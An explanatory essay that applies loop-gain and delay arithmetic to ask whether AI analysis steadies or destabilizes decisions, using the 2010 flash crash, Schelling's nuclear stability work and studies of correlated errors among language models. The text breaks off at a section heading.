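# Does AI analysis stabilize or destabilize the pace of decisions in finance, diplomacy and the military?

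## What decision tempo is, and when a chain of reactions is stable

Decision tempo is how quickly and how often an institution moves from new information to action. Soldiers use the word "tempo" most, but it applies equally to a bank deciding whether to call in a loan or a foreign ministry deciding how to answer a protest. In all of these institutions, software now produces part of the analysis used to make decisions, such as forecasts of prices and defaults, warnings of attack, and estimates of what a rival government will do next. Some of this analysis comes from statistical models and some from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions, reason and act through other programs.

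Optimists about AI analysis expect earlier and better information to help institutions make small corrections in time, rather than large ones late. Critics expect institutions that react to each other within seconds, often using similar analysis, to turn a minor error into a crisis before anyone can step in. They often cite the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Either side can be right, depending on the system, and simple arithmetic shows which view applies to a given one.

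### Speed, swings and growth

The two parts of tempo, how quickly decisions are made and how often, can change separately. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how US military staffs plan air sorties for every day, with each day's plan needing 72 hours of lead time. Software that cut the 72 hours to 24 would make these decisions quicker but no more frequent.

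Military writers also compare tempo with the opponent's. The US Army's manual of terms, quoted in The Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo (#158)*, defines tempo as the speed and rhythm of operations over time relative to the enemy's. *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's center for command and control (C2COE), uses "speed" for "the sensor and the shooter" and "tempo" for the higher levels of command. It argues that at the operational level the quality and timing of assessments matter but making the decision itself faster changes nothing, a claim that is true of some systems and badly wrong for others.

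People in this debate tend to confuse tempo, volatility and stability. Tempo is how quickly decisions are made. Volatility is the size of the swings in a price, a policy or a military posture over a given period. A system is stable if a disturbance shrinks, rather than grows, over successive rounds of reaction.

Tempo, volatility and stability are separate properties of a system. A dealer who updates price quotes a thousand times a second in a quiet market has a very high tempo, but the price swings are tiny. The price of grain is volatile but stable if it jumps with every harvest and returns to its usual level each time. An arms race in which each side responds to one new missile with two of its own is unstable, even if each round takes years.

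### Two institutions that react to each other

Two institutions, A and B, might be banks that hold the same bonds or armies on either side of a border. Something pushes A one unit away from its usual position, so that it sells some bonds or moves a brigade forward. B reacts with strength *b*, moving *b* units for every unit A has moved. A then reacts to B with strength *a*. After this round the disturbance of 1 has become *ab*, and every further round multiplies it by *ab* again. The product *ab* is called the loop gain. If it is below 1 in size, the disturbance dies out, and if it is above 1, the disturbance grows.

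If *a* = *b* = 0.8, each side answers a move with a somewhat smaller one, and the loop gain is 0.64. The disturbance shrinks from 1 to 0.64, then 0.41, then 0.26, and after six rounds less than a tenth of it remains. If *a* = *b* = 1.1, each side overreacts by a tenth, and the loop gain is 1.21. The disturbance more than doubles after four rounds and is about ten times its original size after twelve. This can happen without either institution looking reckless, because an official at A who sees only A's own conduct sees a reaction 10 percent larger than its cause and can't tell from that figure that the disturbance is growing every round.

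Stability depends only on the loop gain, the product of the two parties' reaction strengths, so one restrained party can keep the system stable even if the other reacts strongly. If A reacts with strength 1.5 and B with 0.6, the loop gain is 0.9 and the disturbance fades. Countering the other side's moves does not guarantee stability. If A reacts with 1.1 and B with −1.1, buying when A sells, the loop gain is −1.21 and A's position swings back and forth in ever larger steps.

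A faster clock shortens each round without changing the loop gain, so a disturbance dies out sooner in a stable pair and grows sooner in an unstable one. With a loop gain of 1.21, the disturbance grows tenfold in about twelve days at one round a day, and in about twelve minutes at one round a minute. If a supervisor needs a full day to notice trouble and step in, the disturbance will have reached 1.21 times its original size at one round a day, but 97 times at one round an hour. With a loop gain of 0.64, the hourly clock is a benefit, since the disturbance is nearly gone after six hours instead of six days.

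This holds for uneven delays too. The mathematical paper *Pantograph Difference Equations* (2026) analyzes a system whose next position depends partly on its current position, with strength λ, and partly on an older one, with strength δ. If the sizes of λ and δ add up to less than 1, the system settles whatever the delay, provided that old information eventually drops out of use. If both are positive and add up to more than 1, no choice of delay makes it settle. So when reactions push in the same direction as the original disturbance, slowing everyone down gives people time to intervene but does not by itself make an unstable chain stable.

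In this model, volatility can also rise while the system remains stable. Suppose that A receives a new random shock of typical size 1 in every round, instead of a single push. If the loop gain *g* is below 1, A's typical distance from its usual position is 1/√(1 − *g*²), which is 1.3 at *g* = 0.64 and 2.3 at *g* = 0.9. Both systems are stable, but the second swings nearly twice as widely. Halving the shocks would reduce its swings to about 1.15 without changing the loop gain. Reducing shocks in this way is the simplest way for better analysis to calm an institution.

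Real reactions are rarely so regular. A bank may sell a little when prices fall by 1 percent and a great deal when they fall by 10, because the larger fall breaches its loss limits. Its loop with other banks can then have a gain of 0.64 for small disturbances and 1.21 for large ones, so years of quick recoveries are weak evidence about the next big shock. The selling also can't grow forever, because a bank can sell only what it owns. The loop gain therefore shows whether a disturbance is growing or shrinking only while the reaction strengths stay the same.

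### When speed steadies a system

Many decisions are corrections toward a target. A central bank steers inflation toward a chosen rate, and a fund manager steers a portfolio back toward its intended mix. Let *x* be the gap between the current state and the target. At each step the institution removes *k* times the gap it sees. A strength of *k* = 1 closes that gap exactly, and *k* = 1.5 overshoots by half of it.

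If the institution sees the current gap, the next gap is $x_{n+1} = (1-k)\,x_n$, which shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. If it sees the gap as it was one step earlier, the next gap is $x_{n+1} = x_n - k\,x_{n-1}$, which eventually closes only if *k* is between 0 and 1. A correction of strength 1.5 therefore works only if the institution sees the current gap. The table shows what happens to a gap of 1 that opens at step 0, with no gap before it.

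| Step | Gap with current information | Gap with information one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.63 |

With current information, the institution overshoots, notices, and makes a smaller correction each time. If its information is old, it does nothing at step 1 because it has not yet seen the gap, and at step 3 it corrects again for a gap it has already closed and overshot. Over a long run with old information, more than a third of its corrections push in the wrong direction, and the swings grow by roughly 22 percent a step.

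Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the general limit, which earlier mathematicians had established. If the information is *d* steps old, the strength of the correction, *k*, must be less than 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)). That limit is 2 for current information, 1 for information one step old, about 0.62 for two steps and about 0.45 for three. An institution must therefore make smaller corrections when its information is older, but it can still be stable. For example, a correction of *k* = 0.5 is stable with information one step old.

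This is the situation that most favors fast analysis. The guarantee in *Pantograph Difference Equations* does not cover these corrections, because the gap persists from one step to the next unless someone acts on it (λ is 1, and any correction takes the sum above 1). The outcome can therefore depend on the delay, and analysis that removes the delay can make a growing oscillation fade.

Two things can cancel the gain. An institution may react more strongly because its information is better, and above *k* = 2 its reactions are unstable even if the information is current. It may also speed up its decisions without speeding up its information. Suppose a ministry revises its position once a day, using day-old reports, with *k* = 0.8. It is one step behind and stable. If software lets it revise every twelve hours while the reports still take a day to arrive, it is two steps behind. The limit drops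 to 0.62, so the same correction of 0.8 now makes the error grow over successive rounds. The ministry can prevent this by making each revision smaller as revisions become more frequent.

### From national income to nuclear strategy

The same terms apply to bond markets and missile crises because the economist Thomas Schelling worked on both kinds of model. He brought the idea of stability into nuclear strategy in 1958, and *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces it to Schelling's training in macroeconomics a decade earlier. Wilson, a historian of science, drew partly on an interview and letters from Schelling's last years.

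In the 1940s Schelling built models of the national economy in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. These models center on a loop between income and spending. If people spend 64 cents of every additional dollar they receive, a dollar of new investment becomes one person's income, 64 cents of it becomes another's, then 41 cents becomes a third's, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.80 dollars, which economists call the multiplier. A and B produced the same series with reactions of 0.8. If people spent more than a dollar for every additional dollar they received, the total would grow without limit. In 1946 Schelling called such a system "explosive". Wilson writes that Schelling and his teachers assumed the real economy was not explosive and discarded models that were.

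Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two nuclear powers' fears of each other striking first could compound through a "multiplier" effect. He found no such effect in an ordinary two-player game. The players either both attacked or both held back, and the danger never rose gradually. So he let each side's probability of attacking by mistake adjust continually to the other's. The paper's reprint in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980) gives the condition for a stable balance between the two sides, R and C. The amount R's probability rises per unit rise in C's, multiplied by the amount C's rises per unit rise in R's, must be less than 1. This is the rule *ab* < 1, and Wilson's appendix recovers the Keynesian multiplier, 1/(1 − *ab*), from the same passage.

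The word "stable" soon took on another meaning. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had argued for years that the United States should protect its bombers and missiles so they could survive an attack and strike back. After Schelling's paper circulated at RAND, Wohlstetter began to present this protection as the way to a "stable equilibrium", and by December 1958 Schelling had adopted the same view. This led to the idea of crisis stability, which means that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. Crisis stability concerns incentives, but it is connected to loop gain, which concerns the growth of a disturbance. A government that knows its forces would survive has less reason to answer every alarm with an alarm of its own, so its reaction strength falls.

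Schelling never acknowledged the analogy with Keynesian models, in print or to Wilson, and Wilson is wary of it. He points out that the Keynesian models failed in the 1970s, when high inflation coincided with stagnant employment, a combination the models had ruled out. The equations have the same form in both fields, but the values of *a* and *b* don't carry over and have to be estimated for each pair of institutions. Wilson also notes that Schelling left out rates of adjustment. Schelling's condition therefore shows whether fear will grow but not how soon, which is what faster analysis changes.

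The concept also faces a political objection. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his later book, Wilson said that strategists applied it flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred on other grounds. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, adds that "strategic stability" never acquired one agreed definition, although analysts increasingly judge cyber weapons and AI by it. The loop-gain test is harder to misuse in this way, because anyone who calls software destabilizing has to name the reaction it strengthens or the information it makes stale.

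### What AI analysis can change, and who acts on it

AI analysis can alter four quantities in these models, of which delay is the most visible. The Royal Australian Air Force has described a coalition trial in which AI cut battle planning from minutes to seconds while people stayed in charge. AI analysis can also change the strength of reaction. A minister may do more after a confident warning than after a hedged one, and less after a recommendation to wait.

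Accuracy determines what enters the loop. A false alarm is a disturbance, and an analyst or program that correctly identifies a troop movement as a routine exercise prevents the first round of reactions. Finally, correlation determines whether many institutions act independently or as one. Independent mistakes partly cancel out, but a mistake shared by a hundred banks does not, and if those banks also react alike, they affect the market like a single very large seller. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited center for air power, objects to judging military AI by speed alone because this distracts from dangers such as inadvertent escalation. The models support this objection, since speed describes only delay, one of their four factors.

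The effect of all four depends on whether the software advises or acts. A decision-support system analyzes information and suggests options, but a person makes the decision. If the software at A and at B recommends reactions of strength 1.1, and officials on both sides carry out four fifths of what it recommends, the actual reactions have strength 0.88. The loop gain is then 0.77, and the disturbance dies out. If the officials approve everything, the gain is 1.21. The gain is also 1.21 if the software acts by itself, but each round may then take only seconds.

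Human review can stabilize the chain by weakening excessive reactions or catching false ones, but it can also destabilize it by delaying sound corrections. If approval adds one step of delay to a correction of strength 1.5, the result is the one shown in the right-hand column of the table.

The boundary between advising and acting is blurred in practice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of military decision-support systems, including automating steps that carry out a decision, such as sending correctly formatted orders to units. Small Wars Journal describes a shift toward "agentic" AI, systems that sense, reason and act inside the chain of command. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, who write on law and ethics, argue that even a system that formally leaves every decision to a person can leave that person with little influence when time is short and the software's reasoning is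 opaque. Nuclear early warning is one of their cases. An officer there may have full legal authority over the response but only enough time to pass on a recommendation unchanged.

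## Flash crashes: what happens when automated reactions outrun people

A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that reverses within minutes or hours. In the best-documented case, on May 6, 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report, whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

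### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled traders all day, and many of the standing orders to buy or sell had disappeared. By 2:30 p.m. the orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

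High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can trade within thousandths of a second, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Both markets lost about 3 percent in those four minutes.

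With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves, a pattern the regulators called "hot potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter and cancel orders during the halt, and that an auction then set the new price. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. The algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts during the rise and finished at about 2:51.

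By then the sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in many trading firms' own systems, and staff at each firm had to decide whether to resume. Some suspected faulty data, while others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts for individual stocks, and a significant number stopped trading. Some orders to trade at any price were then filled at placeholder quotes, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

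### How volume created selling, and selling created volume

The algorithm's rule made it part of a feedback loop. Suppose that other business produces a steady volume of *V* contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within the minute before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the algorithm sells $s_n$ contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

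$$s_{n+1} = 0.09\,(V + m\,s_n).$$

The loop gain is 0.09*m*, where *m* is the number of times each contract changes hands. If each contract changes hands once, the gain is 0.09 and sales settle about 10 percent above the level that *V* alone would cause. If each changes hands ten times, the gain is 0.9 and sales settle at ten times that level. If each changes hands twelve times, the gain is above 1 and sales grow every minute. The algorithm used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, but its own sales produced part of that volume.

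The feedback loop was probably weaker than the algorithm's rule allowed. High-frequency traders traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of all trading, from which the brokerage Themis Trading calculates a total of 424,000. At its target of 9 percent of trading, the algorithm would have sold about 38,000 contracts in those three minutes, but it sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes to 2:45. It must have fallen behind its target when trading was fastest. It also sold faster after the halt, while prices were rising, than before it, so heavy selling alone can't explain the crash.

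The disappearance of buyers explains much of the rest. Orders to buy E-minis shrank about 46-fold between 2:30 and 2:45. If a sale moves the price in inverse proportion to the volume of buy orders, the same sale moved it about 46 times as far at 2:45 as at 2:30. The gain of the simpler loop, in which falling prices cause sales that push prices down further, would also have risen about 46-fold, even if no trader had reacted more strongly than before. For example, it could have gone from a harmless 0.05 to 2.3.

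### The dispute over who caused it

The regulators' staffs attributed the crash mainly to the large order. Themis Trading objected that the order was not the problem, and that the fast traders' "hot potato" volume had caused the algorithm to finish in 20 minutes. In the model, halving either the algorithm's 9 percent or the number of times contracts change hands halves the loop gain, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between the order and the fast traders. We can still ask who behaved unusually that day.

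Kirilenko and colleagues studied confidential records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. This group's net holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The statistical relationship between its holdings and prices did not change significantly while prices fell, but it did change for slower market makers. The fast traders were trading as usual, whereas the mutual fund company's sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

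This makes the order the more likely trigger, but others were also selling heavily. Investors building up large short positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and the algorithm accounted for less than half of that.

The order was also too small to explain the fall by size alone. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated its effect with a formula fitted to about 400,000 ordinary institutional orders. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, but the actual fall was 5.12 percent. They suspect that speed explains the gap, because the company sold about fifteen times faster than in earlier sales of similar size. In a related model of theirs, the temporary effect of a sale grows in proportion to its speed. Multiplying 0.61 percent by fifteen gives about 9 percent, which is more than the actual fall.

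In 2015 US authorities added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC's head of enforcement, quoted in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015), called him "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash.

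Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested this with 34 days of order-book data. They found that 2,400 additional sell orders, Sarao's typical amount, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the next five seconds, while the crash was about 500 basis points. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, although they can't rule out that some algorithms took his orders as a signal. Their findings support the regulators' original explanation that a large order was badly executed in a nervous market.

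Other researchers point to fragmentation, the spread of US trading over many exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of fragmentation help explain the extreme price moves.

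Late information may also have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues found that trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were published increasingly late, by up to 90 seconds, and that the delay began at about the same time as the crash. At the longest delay, a trader who acts once a second is using prices that are 90 steps old. Under the rule for corrections with old information, that trader could safely correct less than 2 percent of a perceived gap at each step. The regulators' staffs did not think data delays were the main cause, and Aldrich and colleagues call their own finding preliminary.

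### The same loop in 1987, over four days

A slower version of the loop occurred in October 1987. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares or futures as prices fall. These sales could push prices down further. Between October 14 and October 20, the Dow Jones index lost 32 percent, including a 23 percent drop on October 19. Using figures from the official inquiry, Kyle and Obizhaeva put portfolio insurers' sales over four trading days at $13.75 billion, about two thirds of an average day's volume.

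Many economists thought these sales far too small to matter. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers' sales on October 19 came to only one in every 500 shares. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula implies that the four days of sales had a much larger effect, a fall of 12 to 17 percent depending on how they measure earlier trading.

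If they are right, the insurers' selling caused a third to a half of the total fall. If all of that selling was a response to falling prices, this share is the loop gain in the model. With a gain in that range, the feedback multiplies an initial shock by 1.5 to 2 and then dies out. Portfolio insurance would then have made a bad week much worse, but could not have kept a crash going by itself.

The economist Richard Roll objected that markets around the world fell too, although the insurers sold only in the United States. Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that heavy selling in one market spreads to others linked to it. This is plausible, but their estimates depend on where one market ends and the next begins, which they admit nobody has settled.

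The slower pace did not prevent the damage. The insurers' selling ran over four trading days with a weekend in the middle. Market participants had discussed the danger beforehand, but most people dismissed it because they believed such sales could hardly move prices. In 1929 people made better use of the time. Bankers set up a fund of about $750 million to buy shares, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York eased credit, and brokers could spread forced sales over five weeks. The table compares Kyle and Obizhaeva's main predictions with what happened in five crashes.

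| Episode | Amount sold, as a share of average daily volume | Time taken | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales by indebted investors, October 1929 | 265% | One week | 46% | 25% |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67% | Four trading days | 17% | 32% |
| George Soros's futures sale, October 22, 1987 | 2.3% | Minutes | 6% | 22% |
| Société Générale closing a rogue trader's bets, January 2008 | 28% | Three days | 11% | 9% |
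| Mutual fund sale, May 2010 | 1.5% | 20 minutes | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The ratio of the actual fall to the predicted fall was largest in the two sales that took minutes. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that selling quickly causes an additional, temporary fall. The Soros sale also suggests that computers aren't to blame for every flash crash, since a human broker on the trading floor executed it. Prices returned to the previous day's close within about two hours.

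### A crash without a large order

On October 15, 2014, prices of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, dropped by 16 basis points and then rebounded. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 had seen larger moves, all explained by major policy announcements. On October 15, the only notable news was a slightly disappointing retail sales figure, released an hour before the jump.

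The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, finds no single cause. Several large trades came before the 12 minutes, but none was unusual in size, and the staff found no large order behind the jump. Market depth had already dropped sharply in the preceding hour. During the 12 minutes, fast trading firms reduced the size of their orders, while banks quoted worse prices and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Volume rose to between 6 and 10 times its average, according to slides on the *Joint Staff Report* by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues. As in 2010, heavy trading hid a shortage of firms willing to keep the positions they took on.

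The five-second halt of 2010 coincided with the recovery and may have helped, but its timing alone can't prove that it did. In 2014, the Treasury price recovered without a halt. Aldrich and colleagues also found that in 2010 futures and share prices drifted furthest apart after the halt, and that the normal link between the two markets did not return until about 2:55.

### Why the same traders can produce calm days and violent breaks

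There is good evidence that automated trading makes markets work better on ordinary days. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 move to automated price quotes, which the exchange introduced in some stocks before others, allowing a comparison. Algorithmic trading increased, and the spread between the best buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies.

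In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan examined high-frequency trading firms' trades in 120 US stocks. These firms tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary swings. Trading this way helps prices reflect news sooner and reduces noise.

In their study of the May 2010 crash, Aldrich and colleagues found that share orders near New York normally responded to a price change in Chicago within 7 to 8 milliseconds. Light takes almost 4 milliseconds to travel that distance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partner agencies found that fast trading firms supplied the vast majority of depth in the Treasury market, and that spreads were steady and very low by historical standards.

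The gains from this are uneven. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders made about 34 percent of purchases from standing sell orders overall, but 58 percent just before the price rose. This suggests they often bought from slower traders who had not yet updated their prices.

These benefits can exist alongside rare crashes because fast traders limit how much they hold. Suppose the fast traders as a group will hold up to 4,000 E-mini contracts. If sellers offer 3,000 more contracts than buyers want in one minute, and enough buyers arrive in the next, the fast traders can hold the extra contracts in between, and the price hardly moves. On May 6, sales by investors taking large positions exceeded purchases by about 30,000 contracts. Fast traders could cover only a small part of that, and once they approached their limit they started selling too, which added to the selling pressure.

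In a model by the economists Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, such limits stay low because being ready to trade at all times costs money. Dealers therefore keep enough capacity for ordinary imbalances but not for very large ones. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the less efficient market of 1929 may have absorbed shocks better because separate groups of investors each kept money ready for a single stock.

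Average spreads are a poor measure of this weakness. In October 2014, fast firms in the Treasury market kept their spreads narrow but cut the amounts they offered to trade, so spreads alone would have looked healthy as depth disappeared. Studies of ordinary days can therefore be accurate and still miss the risk of a crash. No one has yet proven whether fast trading has made crashes more frequent. The agencies that investigated the Treasury episode asked whether there is a trade-off between better average liquidity and rare, severe breaks, but did not answer the question.

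### How far the comparison with AI analysis goes

Trading algorithms place orders themselves, but people usually decide whether to act on AI analysis. A minister who reads a warning can doubt it, ask for more evidence or wait until morning, so a government that AI only advises can't normally go from calm to crisis in four minutes.

However, the need to persuade people offers only limited protection, because they can be persuaded in advance. In 2010, someone at the mutual fund company chose to use the algorithm, which then determined each sale. Portfolio insurers' clients had likewise accepted a selling rule before prices fell. When futures became unusually cheap, some insurers switched to selling shares directly, but they kept selling. A ministry is in a similar position if it commits to raising its alert level whenever a model's risk score passes a threshold.

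The mistake about volume can also occur in military warning systems, and it doesn't depend on speed. The algorithm relied on a signal that its own actions changed. A warning system that counts a rival's military flights would have the same flaw if some of those flights were responses to alerts that the system had prompted. Its analysts might see growing evidence of hostility, although their own government's actions had caused part of it.

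Human review at first made the 2010 flash crash worse. After the automatic pauses, people at the trading firms saw alarming prices and often chose to stay out. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers when the market most needed them. Buyers and sellers returned later, as firms checked their data and systems. Officials who all become cautious at once could do similar harm by cutting off talks or withdrawing guarantees that other governments rely on.

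The quick recovery is the part of a flash crash that applies least to diplomacy and defense. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades, and investors had a reason to buy shares priced at a penny if they thought them worth more. No authority can cancel a mobilization or a public insult, and relations between governments have no market price that attracts buyers when it falls too low. Keeping the loop gain small is therefore more important in diplomacy and defense than in finance, even though each round takes longer.

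In finance, the difference between advising and acting is already shrinking. Thiago Fauvrelle and Martin Rohár, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warn in an article covered by Paperjam (2025) about "vibe trading", in which private investors follow an AI system's suggestions without seriously checking them. They add that some institutions are starting to use systems that invest without human oversight and change their strategies as they learn. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 80 studies of trading systems that output orders or changes of position, though many of the tests used past prices or simulated markets. An adaptive system might learn to slow down when buyers disappear, which the 2010 algorithm could not do. But its reactions are also harder to predict, because past data offer little guidance on how it will behave under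 extreme stress.

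## Shared models and correlated errors

The trading firms that pulled back from the market in May 2010 had different reasons, but institutions that get their analysis from the same AI model could all make the same mistake at the same time for the same reason. Errors are correlated when several models or analysts make mistakes in the same direction at the same time. The more correlated the errors, the less a market or a government gains from having many analysts instead of one.

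The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes two forms of this danger. Traders who rely on a few widely used models or data sets may hold similar investments and then have to sell them at the same time when prices fall. Lenders who build on the same open-source component may all inherit an error in it and misjudge the same risks. The Bank compares the lending case with the years before 2008, when collective mispricing of risk helped fuel a debt bubble. Such a lending error doesn't depend on speed, since it can build up for years before anyone notices.

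The committee also sees ways AI could steady markets. A fall in prices is less likely to surprise an indebted firm that uses its data well, and investment managers who tailor portfolios to each client could make investors less alike.

### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose that *N* analysts estimate the same quantity, such as the value of a bond. Each analyst's error is zero on average and has variance *σ*², the average of its square. The correlation between any two analysts' errors is *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, multiply every error by every other and by itself, add up the expected values of these *N*² products, and divide by *N*². In *N* of the products an error meets itself, which gives *σ*². The other *N*(*N* − 1) products pair two different analysts and give *ρσ*² each. So the variance is

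$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as analysts join, because their separate mistakes cancel. The second term, *ρσ*², does not depend on *N*, so adding analysts cannot bring the total below it.

Independent analysts have no floor, and the average of *M* of them has variance *σ*²/*M*. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the number of independent analysts that *N* correlated ones are worth:

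$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

However large *N* becomes, this number stays below 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 analysts | Worth of 100 analysts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If 100 institutions of equal size trade on estimates with a typical error of 1, independent errors typically push the market by about 0.1. At a correlation of 0.4, the typical push is 0.64. If the loop gain stays the same, prices then swing more than six times as widely, although the market is no less stable.

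Sharing a model can also change the loop gain, because institutions then react the same way as well as making the same errors. Suppose half of them respond to a price fall by selling with strength 1.2 and the other half by buying with strength 0.8. On average, they sell with strength 0.2, and the fall dies out. If the buyers switch to the sellers' model, the average rises to 1.2 and the fall grows.

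A shared model can make each analyst more accurate but their average less accurate. If ten analysts' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the error of their average has a variance of 0.19. If they all adopt a model that halves each analyst's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.7, the variance of the average nearly doubles, to 0.37. This helps anyone who relies on a single analyst but hurts a market that depends on all ten.

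### How alike language models are

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as the group's forecast. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such markets using copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as the traders. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies chose the right answer in 66 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for a single copy. Between models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40, so ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

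Begin and colleagues trace much of this likeness to preference training, which adjusts a model to give answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent and the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. For a right-or-wrong answer, *σ*² is the error rate times the success rate, so the floor rose from 0.10 to 0.13. The copies made fewer errors but were more likely to make them on the same questions. The test used quiz questions built around popular misconceptions, which may make the models look more alike than they would on other tasks.

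In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the trading decisions of seven LLMs were. They gave each model 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and removed the part of its trading that the gap explained. That part pushes prices toward true value. They then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

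The more capable the two models in a pair, the more alike their remainders were. This was true whether the researchers rated capability by a broad knowledge exam or by users' votes, and capability accounted for roughly half of the differences between pairs either way. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, however many models were included. Those figures imply a correlation of 0.48, so averaging any number of these models reduces the variance at most as much as averaging 2.1 independent ones. The limit for Begin and colleagues' mixed families is 2.5, which is close for such a different task.

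The link with capability is less certain than it looks from the statistics, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and one unusual model can shift all six. Averaging five answers also removes some random variation, which makes the models look more alike than they would in single decisions. The remainder isn't always a mistake, since two models that both sell after an analyst's negative report may both be right.

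### One simulated market, with good and bad information

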